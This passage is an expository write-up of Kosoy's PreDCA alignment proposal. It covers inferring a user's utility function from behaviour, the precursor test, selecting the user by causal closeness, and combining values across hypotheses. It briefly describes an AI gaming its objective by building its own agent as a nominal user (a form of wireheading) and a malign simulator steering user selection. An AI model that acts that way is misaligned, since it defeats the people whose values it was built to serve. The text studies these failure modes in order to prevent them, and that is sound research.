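The full version searches over both the agent's prior and its utility function, and subtracts the length of their joint description. Kosoy says it is easy to check that AIXI has an infinite score, that a computable policy never scores much more than its own length, and that computable policies with arbitrarily high scores exist. One can think of the score as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. Two variants of ADAM are closer to the 2022 formula because they use the chance that a random policy does as well. Whether all three agree up to a constant is an open problem.

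Kosoy also conjectures that chance alone rarely produces agents. A program that turns coin tosses into policies will generate some with very long descriptions, but she expects their average ADAM score to be no higher than about the length of the program. If she is right, complexity alone won't usually make a computation in Alice's building look like an agent.

A commenter on the agenda raised a more serious problem: programs that search for the best action can be very short. For the mugs, one such program is "try every possible policy and follow the one that does best by U". Its length is the bits needed to specify U plus a fixed number for the search, and no policy does better by U. So in any finite problem of this kind, the shortest policy that does at least as well as the agent is never much longer than K(U), and no agent can score above a small constant. AIXI's setting avoids this because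 no program can carry out the full search. However, the commenter argued that a short program can come very close to the ideal if it is allowed an absurdly large number of steps, and that specifying such a number takes only a few more bits.

Kosoy replied that she was aware of this and regards the version with unlimited computation only as a toy model. A realistic version would count computing time as part of a policy's complexity, and she had earlier defined a measure of goal-directed intelligence along these lines. For example, a chess program that plays perfectly by examining every continuation would be short but could never finish its first move. If its running time counts toward its complexity, it is no longer a simple policy that matches a good player, so the player can score well on the measure. PreDCA needs a measure of this kind to recognize Alice as an agent, but the properties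 Kosoy lists are for the version with unlimited computation.

### The argument that behaviour can't separate values from mistakes

Even a good measure of agency may fail to show what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer who knew everything a person would ever do, and preferred simple explanations, still couldn't tell the person's values from her mistakes. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all her reasoning and biases. An observer who knows her policy has to find a p and an R for which p(R) equals that policy.

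They first show that behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. For any reward function R, there is a planner that ignores R and simply returns the policy the observer saw. This is a problem for an AI that is trying to help because, by a theorem of Everitt and colleagues, whatever the AI does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

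Armstrong and Mindermann show that this result persists even when simple explanations get more weight, which usually makes results of this type disappear. Any pair that produces Alice's policy contains the information needed to compute it, so no pair can be much shorter than the policy itself. But some absurd pairs are hardly any longer. In one, Alice wants nothing, and her planner returns her policy regardless. In another, she wants to do exactly what she does and picks the best action at each step. In a third, she wants to do exactly the opposite and always picks the worst action. A few simple operations turn the policy into any of these pairs, so the pairs are among the simplest explanations available.

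Reversing the signs of both the true planner and the true reward function also gives a pair that produces the same behavior and is about equally simple. The hypothesis that Alice loves her brother and usually acts sensibly is therefore about as simple as the hypothesis that she hates him and is systematically wrong about how to harm him.

These results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true pair has a one-symbol name. Armstrong and Mindermann make "reasonable" precise by requiring that such operations, including the reversal of signs, add only a few bits. They conjecture, but can't prove, that the true pair is more complex than the absurd ones, and they support this with examples. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person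 would have to specify the size of this effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Slovic and Tversky found that people gave different answers about which choices were rational in a puzzle about lotteries, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes, so they must share assumptions beyond simplicity that they didn't learn from observation. An AI would need such assumptions too. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as approximately rational.

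### How Kosoy answers

Kosoy argues in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that one can infer a utility function from a policy after all. She looks for the utility function with the highest ADAM score, or close to it, rather than the shortest pair, as Armstrong and Mindermann do. A function that only rewards following Alice's policy takes about as many bits as the policy, so it scores about zero at best and is ruled out if Alice's own score is well above zero.

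The other absurd pairs fail too. If Alice wants nothing, every policy does as well as hers, so her g is zero. If she wants the opposite of what she does, her policy is the worst possible one for her goal, and every policy again does at least as well. Reversing the signs in the true pair gives a similar result. That is why "pick blue" scored about −5 in the example with the mugs, although it is just as simple as "pick red".

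The theorem still holds, because it allows any planner, whereas Kosoy's measure in effect assumes that an agent is good at getting what it wants. That assumption rules out a planner that always does the opposite. Read as ordinary Bayesian inference, the rule in *PreDCA* makes roughly this assumption about skill: an agent is as likely to rank between the top tenth and the top hundredth of random policies as between the top hundredth and the top thousandth, and it has almost no chance of ranking at the very bottom. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, this is a normative assumption. Most people would accept such a mild assumption about Alice, but her behaviour alone can't establish it.

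Other methods make comparable assumptions. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues base their measure on a technique for learning goals from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the assumption behind that family of techniques as noisy rationality, meaning that the probability of a person choosing an action rises exponentially with the action's value. MacDermott and colleagues say the work closest to their own is a 2018 method by Orseau and colleagues for deciding whether a system is an agent or "just a device". That method also gives simple utility functions more weight, and it models an agent as acting optimally except for a fixed share of random actions.

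A regular bias is harder to deal with than random noise. Suppose Alice picked the 1,000 blue mugs in the longer example only because they were at eye level in the shop. Adding "except when the blue one is at eye level" to "pick red" might take 20 more bits. With uniform policies, this raises g from about 5,300 to 10,000, so the AI would conclude that Alice likes blue mugs at eye level. With simple policies favoured, both functions score about zero, so the AI has no reason to choose either. Penalising computing time probably wouldn't help, since noticing where a mug stands takes very little computation. Kosoy's reply therefore deals with the absurd explanations but doesn't stop the AI from the more ordinary mistake of treating a habit as a value.

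### Whether people have a utility function

Kosoy rejects the objection that people are too irrational to have a utility function. She suspects that much of the behavioural research behind it would not replicate. Her main reply is that people recognize irrational behaviour as irrational, and that they change what they do when they learn about a bias, unless the bias is too small to bother with. She takes this as evidence that biases are not part of what people want. She attributes them to limited information or computing power, to errors that would shrink as the agent's resources grew, and to noise or other influences outside the person's thinking.

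This suggests a test for the mug example. Alice's policy includes what she would do if somebody told her about the shop's trick. If she would then go back to red, the simple claim that she likes blue mugs at eye level is false. The test is inconclusive, though, because the AI could use a few more bits to describe her as liking them only while nobody has mentioned the trick. And when Alice agrees that she was being irrational, she is making the kind of judgment that Armstrong and Mindermann found to be unstable. They cite evidence that people's reports of their own values can depend on the order of the questions.

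Kosoy also argues that anyone who asks whether an AI is aligned with people already assumes that people have fairly well-defined values, since otherwise the question would make no sense. She compares this assumption to the idea that the sun has a centre of mass, which astronomers can use in calculations even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. This is a fair answer to someone who wants aligned AI but denies that people have values. It doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, who accept that people have values but deny that behaviour and simplicity are enough to identify them.

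Alice might also consist of several agents with different goals, or her values might change from year to year. Kosoy says the framework may have to be extended to cover such cases, or the parts may cooperate so well that they act like a single agent. She prefers to develop the simplest model first and complicate it only when it clearly fails.

### What a policy leaves undetermined

Even if Alice has a utility function, her policy may not determine it. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying every utility by the same positive number, never changes a decision. Other changes, such as squaring a utility function that is never negative, keep all outcomes in the same order but can change her choices between gambles. Suppose Alice can have 6 units of utility for certain, or a coin toss for 10 or 0. The coin toss averages 5, so she takes the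 6. After squaring, the certain option gives 36 and the coin toss averages 50, so she would take the coin toss. The AI can therefore learn more from her choices between gambles than from her ranking of outcomes.

A more serious ambiguity comes from Alice's limits as an agent. Kosoy expects that an AI can recover an agent's utility function almost exactly only as the agent's score grows without bound. An agent with an infinite score already has an optimal policy, so an AI that knew its goal could not improve on it. Alice's score is finite, so many utility functions will explain her policy nearly as well as the true one. Kosoy warns that the AI's error about her goal might cancel out whatever it gains by pursuing the goal more skilfully. In the ten-choice example, "pick red" was only about three times as probable as a bare list of Alice's choices. An AI that acted on the most probable function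 would often act on the wrong one.

Different combinations of beliefs and utilities can also produce the same behavior. Suppose carrying an umbrella lowers Alice's utility by 1 unit, and she carries one every day. She might think the chance of rain is 10% and count getting wet as a loss of 20, or she might think it is 50% and count getting wet as a loss of 4. Either way, she expects to lose 2 units if she goes without an umbrella, so she carries one. Kosoy notes that when neither beliefs nor utilities are known, it makes sense to try to recover only their product. Here the product is 2 units, and the AI can't learn anything more about how much Alice minds the rain from the umbrella alone.

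The problem is unsolved even for a perfect agent with known beliefs. Kosoy conjectured that if two computable utility functions make the same policy optimal in AIXI's sense, they must be locally equivalent. This means that every possible infinite history has a neighbourhood, made up of all histories that share a long enough beginning with it, where one function equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. The multiplier and the constant may differ between neighbourhoods.

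A commenter asked whether one could slightly change a utility function at a point far from anything the agent would do. In Go, for instance, making one strange losing position slightly worse shouldn't affect the winning strategy. Kosoy conceded that the conjecture as stated was false. One can pick an action that the optimal policy never chooses and set the utility of everything that follows it to zero, the lowest value allowed. The action becomes even less attractive, so the same policy remains optimal, but the new function no longer reflects how the agent ranks the outcomes that would have followed. Kosoy suggested possible repairs, and according to the updated agenda, other versions of the conjecture might be true.

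The counterexample matters for PreDCA because a powerful AI can bring about situations that Alice would never have reached by herself. Suppose she never considers moving to another continent. Her policy may contain little information about which life she would prefer there, and the simplest utility function that fits her existing choices could rank those lives in almost any order. The preference for short descriptions still selects a ranking, but nobody has proved that this ranking will match Alice's preferences.

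### Counting thoughts as behaviour

So far a policy has included only an agent's visible actions. Two programs can play noughts and crosses identically, one by working out the consequences of each move and the other by looking each move up in a table. If a policy consists only of moves, both programs get the same g, even though only the first is working towards a win.

Kosoy intends "policy" to cover more than this. In her model of "metacognitive agents", an agent has the usual actions and observations, plus an internal interface that lets it run programs and see their outputs. Choosing which program to run is an action, and the program's output is an observation. If evaluating a position in noughts and crosses counts as running a program, the two players have different policies. If the evaluation had favoured another square, the first player would have moved there, while the second would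 have made the same move. The physicalist theory can represent this difference because its hypotheses include false outputs of programs as well as true ones.

The AI could then recognize some of Alice's mistakes as mistakes. Suppose she adds up two restaurant bills in her head, gets one wrong, and so chooses the more expensive restaurant. Her visible behaviour fits a preference for spending more. But if her mental arithmetic counts as part of her policy, the AI can see that she worked out two totals and chose the lower one. A goal of spending less then explains both her choice and why she did the sums. This would support Kosoy's view that many errors come from limited computing power rather than from what people want. It might also help with the mugs, if their position on the shelf affects which one Alice picks up without being part of her deliberation.

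Looking inside Alice gives the AI more evidence, but the AI still needs assumptions. If each internal step is treated as another action, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to the larger policy, and for any reward function there is still some planner that fits that policy. The AI also needs to know where Alice's inputs and outputs are. They might be the light on her retina and the contraction of her muscles, or electrical signals at the surface of her brain or her cortex, and her inner monologue may or may not be among them. Kosoy hopes that physicalism and ADAM together can determine where the inputs and outputs are, and speculates that a metacognitive version would treat part of a person's mental life as information passing through the internal interface. She says she doesn't know how this would turn out for humans, and would like to combine the theory with brain science once the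 theory is much more mature.

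## Finding the AI's precursors and choosing the user among them

The AI now has a list of agents and a guess at what each one wants. The list includes Alice, her colleague, the cat and several billion other people. The AI can't use the score g − K(U) to choose which of them to serve, because Alice's colleague is as much an agent as she is. So the AI narrows the list to its precursors, then picks its user from those.

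### The precursor test

Under a hypothesis Θ, an agent H is a precursor of the AI, G, if there is some policy σ such that G's source code would not run if H followed σ. Kosoy leaves some details for later, such as how to treat an H that exists only with a certain probability.

Alice passes the test because she could have left the start key alone. Her colleague and the cat pass because they could have cut the power. The AI doesn't apply the test to the thermostat controller because the controller is barely an agent, even though it could have overheated the room until the computer shut down.

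H needs only one such policy, however unlikely or out of character. The AI imagines placing any policy inside H's boundary, so the test counts anything H's body could have done, regardless of H's mind. The cat could have walked across the keyboard and typed the command that erases the AI's files, although no cat would know to do this. Alice's great-grandmother could have stayed single. Aliens a thousand light years away could have sent a fleet long ago. Kosoy accepts that the test includes every human who ever lived and perhaps some earlier hominids. It excludes agents too distant to have affected the office in time, such as aliens whose light has not yet reached Earth.

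Here, "doesn't run" can only mean that the hypothesis no longer guarantees that G runs, because the original bridge transform can show that a program runs but never that it doesn't. If Θ is too coarse to guarantee that G runs in the first place, every agent passes the test. The conservative bridge transform in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* doesn't have this limitation, so it may suit the definition better.

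### Why the AI can't create its own user

Although the test admits so many agents, it excludes any agent that the AI creates. If a robot built by G could count as the user, G could build one whose only goal is a blank screen, then switch off the screen and get a perfect score. This would be a form of wireheading in which the AI chooses whom to please instead of tampering with a rating.

When the AI lists the agents in a hypothesis, it applies the bridge transform without assuming anything about its own policy. This excludes a robot that the AI would build under some policies but not others, because nothing guarantees that the robot's program runs. It also excludes a version of Alice whose brain the AI has altered so much that a different program describes her.

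Other agents may come into being after the start no matter what G does. For example, a rival company might build its own AI as soon as it hears that G exists. Such an agent can be on the list, but it fails the precursor test because G's code has already run by the time the agent could affect whether it runs.

### When a hypothesis already settles what Alice does

To suppose that H follows σ, the AI keeps only the weightings in Θ consistent with this, as it does when it evaluates its own actions. Kosoy tentatively calls this a hard counterfactual. The AI always has Knightian uncertainty about its own actions, but it may have none about Alice's.

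Suppose Θ implies that Alice presses the start key. If the AI then assumes that she doesn't press it, only the zero weighting remains, and a hypothesis that contains nothing else is inconsistent. A reader asked Kosoy why this was a problem, since G's code obviously wouldn't run if Alice had not started it. She replied that the assumption leads to a contradiction rather than to a world without G, and "it is not clear what to do with that".

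Both obvious ways of handling an inconsistent hypothesis fail. Such a hypothesis describes no possible world, so one can equally well say that G never runs in it or that G always does. If the AI assumes that G doesn't run, every agent whose behaviour Θ determines counts as a precursor, including aliens too distant to have had any effect. If the AI instead treats the test as failed, it excludes Alice under exactly those hypotheses in which she certainly started the AI.

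Kosoy suggests that such hypotheses may be too complex to matter. This is plausible, because a hypothesis that rules out the other outputs of Alice's program has to identify that program, and a description of a person is very long. But she is guessing how complex the hypotheses are and offers no proof.

A hypothesis that leaves Alice's choice completely open has a different problem. Under it, Alice may or may not start the AI, whatever the AI is like. Because the AI plans for the worst case, it has to allow for never being started, so no policy can guarantee more utility than a world without the AI would have. Kosoy says this is liable to make the hypothesis "effectively falsified", meaning it would have little or no influence on what the AI does.

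She thinks a third kind of hypothesis is plausible, in which Alice's choice depends on what she expects the AI to do. This is similar to Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor decides how much money to put in a box by predicting what the player will choose. Suppose Alice has studied the AI's design and will start it only if she expects it to help her. Θ then allows both choices, so the test works. The AI can also guarantee its own existence by having a helpful policy, so the worst case doesn't make the hypothesis useless. This hypothesis fits a careful developer well, but not someone who starts the AI without thinking about what it will do.

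### Soft counterfactuals

Kosoy's repair is to make the hypothesis vaguer before changing anything in it. A coarsening of Θ is a less informative hypothesis that allows everything Θ allows, and usually more. If Θ implies that Alice presses the key, one coarsening keeps the rest of the office as it is and leaves her choice open. Kosoy calls the result a soft counterfactual, and the AI computes it in three steps:

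1. Take all the coarsenings of Θ in the simplicity prior, including Θ itself, and mix them according to their prior weights.
2. Suppose that H follows σ, and drop every weighting that is inconsistent with this.
3. Scale up what remains until the largest weightings add up to one.

The third step is necessary because Kosoy and Appel require a proper hypothesis to contain at least one full probability distribution, and the second step may leave none.

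Suppose for now that Θ has only one coarsening besides itself, Θ′. Under Θ′, the AI runs if and only if Alice presses the key, and she may or may not press it. Θ adds the claim that she presses it. Suppose this claim takes two more bits, which is far too few for a real person but keeps the numbers simple. Θ′ then has four times the weight of Θ, so the mixture is 80% Θ′ and 20% Θ. When the AI supposes that Alice leaves the key alone, Θ contributes nothing, and Θ′ contributes a world where the AI doesn't run, with a weight of 0.8. Multiplying by 1.25 restores the total to one. The AI doesn't run in any of the remaining worlds, so Alice is a precursor. For an alien beyond reach, the corresponding coarsening would leave the alien's choice open but still have Alice pressing the key, so the AI would run whatever the alien did.

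The example leaves out the vaguest coarsening, on which anything may happen. It is a coarsening of every hypothesis and has a very short description. If it takes 10 bits and Θ′ takes 100, it has 2<sup>90</sup> times the weight of Θ′, so Θ′ will barely affect the mixture. But on this coarsening nothing guarantees that the AI runs, whoever we make the supposition about, so the distant alien passes the test along with Alice. Kosoy's three steps limit how complex a coarsening can be, by giving complex ones little weight, but not how vague it can be. A working version would need a limit on vagueness, or a rule that compares the AI's chance of running with and without the supposition.

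### Applying the bridge transform twice

Kosoy later proposed a definition of causation that she considered more elegant because it doesn't require the AI to impose a policy on anyone. The bridge transform finds the programs that the physical world depends on. If we replace the physical world with a record of whether G is running, the transform should find the programs that this record depends on.

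Let R be the full list of programs, Q the part of the list that makes up G's code, and Δ the set of ways to assign outputs to the programs in Q. The AI applies the bridge transform to Θ and obtains weightings over outputs, manifest facts and physical states. It then discards the physical states and all the facts that don't concern Q. This leaves a hypothesis over Γ × 2<sup>Δ</sup>, in which the manifest facts about G take the place of the physical state. The AI applies the bridge transform again, to this hypothesis, and obtains a new set α, which shows which programs' outputs the facts about G depend on. If Alice's program had returned "leave the key alone", there would be no manifest facts about G, so α should rule out that output. When Q = R, the procedure returns every running program, by the theorem that repeating the transform adds nothing.

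Kosoy isn't sure how the AI should discard the facts that don't concern Q. In the earlier example, an alarm rings whenever two programs disagree. It is silent, so both return 0 or both return 1. Suppose that both in fact return 0, and that Q contains only the first program. If the AI lists every output of the first program that is consistent with the facts, it gets 0 and 1, so nothing about that program is manifest. If it first fills in the second program's true output, only 0 remains, so the first program's output is manifest. The bridge transform permits either method, and the two can give different answers about what causes what.

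Certainty causes the opposite problem here. A program can count as a cause of G even if it had nothing to do with G, because the second application, like the first, counts any output that is certain under the hypothesis as manifest. If it is certain under the hypothesis that Alice pressed the key correctly, she counts as a cause, but so does the unreachable alien if it is also certain what the alien had for breakfast.

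This definition also covers one agent's influence on another. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* treats a program with a particular input as a single computation, so "Alice sees the word HELLO" means that the computation "Alice's program, given HELLO" is running. If the AI's output determines whether that computation runs, the AI has affected what Alice sees.

The first of Kosoy's main concerns about the protocol is that there may be "major conceptual holes in the definition of precursors". She thinks more informal analysis could help, but that sufficient confidence would require mathematical research on physicalism, particularly on how several agents interact within it.

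### Sorting the precursors

In the 2022 version, the AI sorts precursors into three rough classes. The table shows where Kosoy wants the classifier to put some of them.

| Precursor | Class | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, her colleague, her great-grandmother | Benign | Remains a candidate for the user |
| The cat, or an earlier AI that wrote some of G's code | Irrelevant | The AI ignores it |
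| A superintelligence that simulates the office | Malign | The AI discards the whole hypothesis |

The classifier can make some mistakes without doing harm. It needs to recognize only one of the malign precursors in a malign hypothesis to reject that hypothesis, and Kosoy requires it to do this only for most malign hypotheses, weighted by probability.

One of its tools is the intelligence measure g. Engineers would estimate the range of g in which humans fall, expecting the cat to score below it and a superintelligence well above. An AI system of roughly human ability could fall within the range, so Kosoy would also consider the computing resources an agent appears to have. A candidate whose policy makes sense only if it can do a million long divisions in a second isn't a person, whatever its g. She adds that engineers will probably know a lot about the other AIs in the world and might be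 able to build a very rough model of a human from neuroscience.

Aliens are difficult to classify. Kosoy wants the AI to ignore non-human agents in its real past, but also to discard any hypothesis with a precursor that is definitely not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. If intelligent aliens could have reached Earth, both rules would apply to them, and an AI that followed the second would discard the true hypothesis. To avoid this, the classifier would have to distinguish aliens that merely exist from aliens that run simulations, and g may not help, since both could be far more intelligent than people.

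Kosoy said in 2022 that she had no concrete plan for building a good enough classifier, because it "requires inputs from outside of computer science". She then proposed choosing the user by how closely an agent interacts with the AI, partly to make the protocol depend less on the other criteria.

### Measuring closeness

"Close" here means causally close, not physically close. The AI first works out which agents its earliest actions could affect, and when. These moments form a future cone that starts when the AI does. It then picks a later time t while it is running and works out which agents' actions could affect what it observes by then, and when those actions would occur. These moments form a past cone that ends at t. An agent is in both cones if the AI has already affected it and its response can still reach the AI by time t. For a small t, only agents that respond quickly are in both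 cones. As a first approximation, Kosoy takes the user to be the precursor that is in both cones at the smallest t.

To measure its influence on another agent, the AI supposes that it takes random actions and calculates how much seeing the agent's observations would reduce uncertainty about those actions. This reduction is called mutual information and is measured in bits. The AI considers these actions only within a hypothesis, so it doesn't have to print random characters on Alice's screen.

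The actions have to be random, because otherwise a coincidence could look like influence. Suppose the AI always prints a greeting at nine o'clock, when the church bells ring. Somebody who hears the bells can tell when the greeting appears without being affected by the AI. If the AI supposes that it prints greetings at random times, hearing the bells no longer helps anyone predict them. Randomness also helps the AI avoid missing real influence. If the AI were certain to print the same word every time, Alice would learn nothing new by reading it, and the measure would be zero even though she was looking at the screen.

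Suppose the AI outputs eight random bits. Alice reads all of them without error, so her observations carry 8 bits of information about the output. Her colleague hears a beep through the wall when the first bit is 1, but he misjudges that bit 10% of the time and learns nothing about the other seven. His observations carry 1 + 0.9 log<sub>2</sub> 0.9 + 0.1 log<sub>2</sub> 0.1 bits, or about 0.53. The table adds other precursors, with made-up response times.

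| Precursor | What it picks up | Information (bits) | Earliest response to reach the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | All eight bits, without error | 8 | 1 second |
| Colleague | One bit, with 10% error | 0.53 | 10 seconds |
| Cat, woken by the fan | One bit, with 40% error | 0.03 | half a second |
| Aliens four light years away with a perfect receiver | All eight bits, without error | 8 | 8 years |
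| Great-grandmother, long dead | Nothing | 0 | never |

This removes most of the agents that passed the precursor test. Dead people are never in the future cone, and the aliens are in both cones only if t is at least eight years. However, the cat responds before Alice does, so the result depends on how much information counts as influence. The closest precursor is the cat if the threshold is 0.01 bits and Alice if it is 1 bit.

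Measuring influence in the other direction is harder. Alice can see every character that the AI prints, but the AI's sensors can't record every nerve signal that leaves her brain. Kosoy therefore suggests setting t so that only the user should be in both cones, and then choosing the agent that stays in both at the highest information threshold. With t set to two seconds, only Alice and the cat are left. If Alice answers by pressing one of 32 keys at random, the AI receives 5 bits, so she stays in both cones up to a threshold of 5 bits, while the cat drops out above 0.03.

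To measure what it receives from Alice, the AI has to suppose that she acts at random. This supposition contradicts any hypothesis that determines what she types, so the AI needs soft counterfactuals for this step too.

Closeness can't replace the precursor test. A robot built by the AI could read and answer millions of bits a second, which would make it far closer than Alice. Kosoy says that without the precursor test, the AI could create a new agent and make it "the nominal 'user'". She also doubts that closeness makes the search for malign agents unnecessary, because a simulator might arrange its simulation so that the AI selects a malign agent as the user.

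*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a simpler arrangement in which the AI is switched on in a room with its user. The user can see everything it prints, and a camera shows it much of what the user does, so early on it has a tight causal loop only with the user. Kosoy warns in a footnote that engineers would have to set the threshold for agency correctly and make sure that no other agent is in the room. Otherwise they risk "the AI version of 'The Fly'", after the film in which a scientist tests his teleporter without noticing the fly inside it.

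### Choosing a program to stand for Alice

The AI has to infer Alice's program from her behaviour, but infinitely many programs fit everything she has been seen to do. These programs differ in what they would do in situations she has not met. *PreDCA* selects the program that is most clearly an agent, meaning the one with the highest g − K(U).

Suppose Alice's utility function takes 40 bits, and consider three programs that match her behaviour so far. The values of g are invented.

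| Program | What it does in new situations | g | g − K(U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice as she is | Pursues her goal with her usual skill | 100 | 60 |
| A recording | Nothing | 70 | 30 |
| An improved Alice | Pursues her goal almost perfectly | 150 | 110 |

The rule correctly rejects the recording, but it prefers the improved Alice to the real one. This can exclude Alice even if both versions have the same utility function and would therefore give the AI the same values. In *PreDCA*, the AI chooses a program for each candidate before checking whether that program's g falls in the human range. If that range is 80 to 120, the AI picks the improved Alice and rejects her as too intelligent to be human, which also eliminates the real Alice. Checking the range first would avoid this.

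A program could also match Alice's behaviour up to today and then pursue a different goal that is much easier to describe. The switch makes the program longer, but the score subtracts only the length of the utility function, so the rule doesn't penalize the extra length. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* says that the protocol still needs a way to choose between equivalent candidates, probably by description complexity. If that means the length of the program, it would count against both the improved Alice and the one who changes her goal, because each adds something to Alice's own program.

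Kosoy also proposes a condition on what goes on inside the agent. If a model of Alice thinks by running other programs, the physical world has to determine the results of those programs. For example, a model in which she adds up two restaurant bills is acceptable only if the physical world determines the sums, presumably because her brain did them. Kosoy thinks this condition is necessary but may be too weak, since it doesn't seem to require a causal link between the computation and what the agent observes. A calculator next door that happened to add up the same two bills would satisfy it.

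### When there isn't one person at the keyboard

Suppose Alice's colleague brings in a second keyboard and they start the AI together. If the closest precursor is the user, a difference of a few hundredths of a second in their reaction times may determine whose values the AI serves. In the 2023 version, Kosoy would instead count everyone within a certain closeness as a user, and the AI would discard any hypothesis that contained several users or none. The true hypothesis here contains two users, so the AI would discard it and act on false ones. Kosoy assumes a single user for simplicity and leaves groups "as an exercise to the reader". She speculates that the AI might help arrange cooperation among everyone who could have affected the creation of this AI or a similar one.

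The problem arises even when Alice is alone in the room, because if a whole society can count as a program, so can her employer. The company could have cancelled the project, so it is a precursor. It may also be an agent, with profit as a goal that is easy to state and hard to achieve. Closeness can't exclude it. Alice is part of the company, so the company observes whatever she reads on the screen, and its observations carry at least as much information about the AI's output as hers do. Only the human range of g and the rough model of a human could still exclude it. A large company might well score above the human range, but a firm of two people might not, and the AI could then take the firm as its user and pursue profit. Parts of Alice raise the same problem. The system in her brain that reads words and moves her fingers responds to the screen at least as quickly as she does, so the AI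 has to rely on the threshold for agency to exclude it.

Suppose instead that Alice works from home and the AI runs in a data centre, where a technician stands beside the machine. Her messages take a second and a half to make the round trip. The technician can see a status light that reveals half a bit about the AI's output, and the AI's microphone picks up his reaction within a second. Kosoy's first approximation would choose the technician if half a bit counts as influence. Kosoy's refined rule chooses Alice if t is two seconds, because much more information passes between her and the AI. If t is one second, Alice isn't in both cones, and the AI chooses the technician again. The engineers would therefore need to know roughly how the user will connect before setting t, and a slow network when the AI first runs could still make it choose the wrong user.

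## Acting on the inferred values

Each hypothesis that survives the sorting comes with a user and a guess at what that user wants, but the AI must choose a single policy. In Kosoy's 2022 version, it combines the values of the people within each hypothesis and then combines the results across hypotheses. She left the exact rule for each step open.

### Combining people

In that version, the AI also takes the values of Alice's colleague into account. It can't just add his utilities to hers, because they have no common unit, and doubling all his numbers would double his influence on the total. The AI could rescale both utility functions so that each person's worst available outcome scores 0 and the best scores 1, but it would still need a rule for weighing one person's gains against the other's.

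Suppose a lopsided plan gives Alice 1 and her colleague 0.1, while an even plan gives each of them 0.5. The lopsided plan has the higher total, 1.1 against 1. The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule that multiplies people's gains over what they would get without a deal. If both would otherwise get 0, the even plan scores higher under this rule, 0.25 against 0.1.

The choice of whose values to include probably matters more than the rule for combining them. Everyone who has ever lived passes the precursor test, and most of them are dead, so a plain sum would give the dead more total weight than the living. Choosing a single user, as Kosoy later suggested, removes the need to combine values.

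### Combining hypotheses

Hypotheses that all have Alice as the user can still differ on what she wants. Suppose two remain. In one, weighted 0.7, she mainly wants to see more of her brother; in the other, weighted 0.3, she mainly wants malaria patients to get treatment. Plan A brings her brother home, and plan B pays for a clinic.

| | Weight | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility if she cares most about her brother | 0.7 | 10 | 0 |
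| Utility if she cares most about malaria | 0.3 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Weighted sum of raw utilities | | 7 | 300 |
| Weighted sum after scaling each row from 0 to 1 | | 0.7 | 0.3 |

An ordinary expected-utility calculation favours the clinic by 300 to 7. That method works when a single utility function scores every possibility, but here each hypothesis has its own. If the clinic were worth 1 instead of 1,000 under the malaria hypothesis, Alice would make all the same choices, yet the sum would favour plan A by 7 to 0.3. Kosoy therefore wants the utilities "somehow normalized" before the AI adds them. If both utility functions run from 0 to 1, the AI chooses plan A.

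Her alternative is a vote on policies, in which each hypothesis gets votes in proportion to its prior probability. The AI still takes its observations into account, because a policy covers every possible history, and what the AI does after its actual history makes no difference under a hypothesis that rules that history out.

Majority votes can go round in a circle, so Kosoy proposes a maximal lottery, which may choose among policies at random. Let m(a, b) be the total weight of the hypotheses that prefer policy a to policy b, minus the weight of those that prefer b to a. A lottery that picks each policy a with probability p(a) is maximal if

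Σ<sub>a</sub> p(a) m(a, b) ≥ 0 for every policy b.

In other words, no single policy beats the lottery on average. Such a lottery always exists when there are finitely many policies. If one policy beats every other, the lottery gives it probability 1. Plan A beats plan B by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the vote selects plan A as well.

The lottery uses chance when no policy beats all the others. Suppose three hypotheses rank policies X, Y and Z from best to worst. One with weight 0.4 ranks them X, Y, Z, one with weight 0.35 ranks them Y, Z, X, and one with weight 0.25 ranks them Z, X, Y. Then X beats Y by 0.3, Y beats Z by 0.5, and Z beats X by 0.2. The maximal lottery picks X 50% of the time, Y 20% and Z 30%.

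Scaling and voting give the same result for plans A and B, but they can give different results once the AI has a third plan. Plan C splits the money and is worth 9 if Alice cares most about her brother and 900 if she cares most about malaria. Plan D is a disaster, worth −90 under the brother hypothesis and 0 under the malaria hypothesis.

| Available plans | Raw sum chooses | Scaled sum chooses | Vote chooses |
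|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B | A | A |
| A, B and C | B | C | A |
| A, B and D | B | B | A |

With plan C available, the vote still chooses A, because the plan that ranks first under a hypothesis with more than half of the weight always wins. The scaled sum chooses C, which is only slightly worse than A under that hypothesis and achieves most of what is valued under the other. But the scaled sum also switches from A to B when plan D is added, although D is not the best plan under either hypothesis. The disaster in plan D widens the range of values under the brother hypothesis, so the difference between A and B shrinks from 1 to 0.1 on that hypothesis's scale.

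This weakness of scaling is serious for a powerful AI because such an AI could cause catastrophes far worse than anything Alice has had to consider. A hypothesis in which she dreads those catastrophes would lose most of its influence over everyday choices.

carado's exposition suggests another reason to vote. According to *PreDCA*, a utility need not be a single number. It could be a list that the AI compares item by item, for example with lives first and comfort second. No scale from 0 to 1 can represent such a ranking for every gamble, but a vote needs only to know which of two policies each hypothesis prefers. carado describes the final step as a composition of the utility functions of all the remaining candidates for the user, perhaps weighted by the AI's belief in each. This faces the same problem of units. Any of these rules also has to cope with the ambiguity in Alice's inferred utility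 function, which Kosoy suggests resolving arbitrarily or by a cautious, risk-averse method.

### When the AI reads the values

The AI serves Alice's values as they were before it started. Kosoy, carado and Soto agree on this but describe the cut-off differently.

Kosoy's version follows from the precursor test, which excludes people once the AI has modified them. carado defines the user as an "instant-agent" that exists before the AI does, rather than the person who goes on living afterwards. Soto says the AI extrapolates the user's utility function only from her actions before the AI existed.

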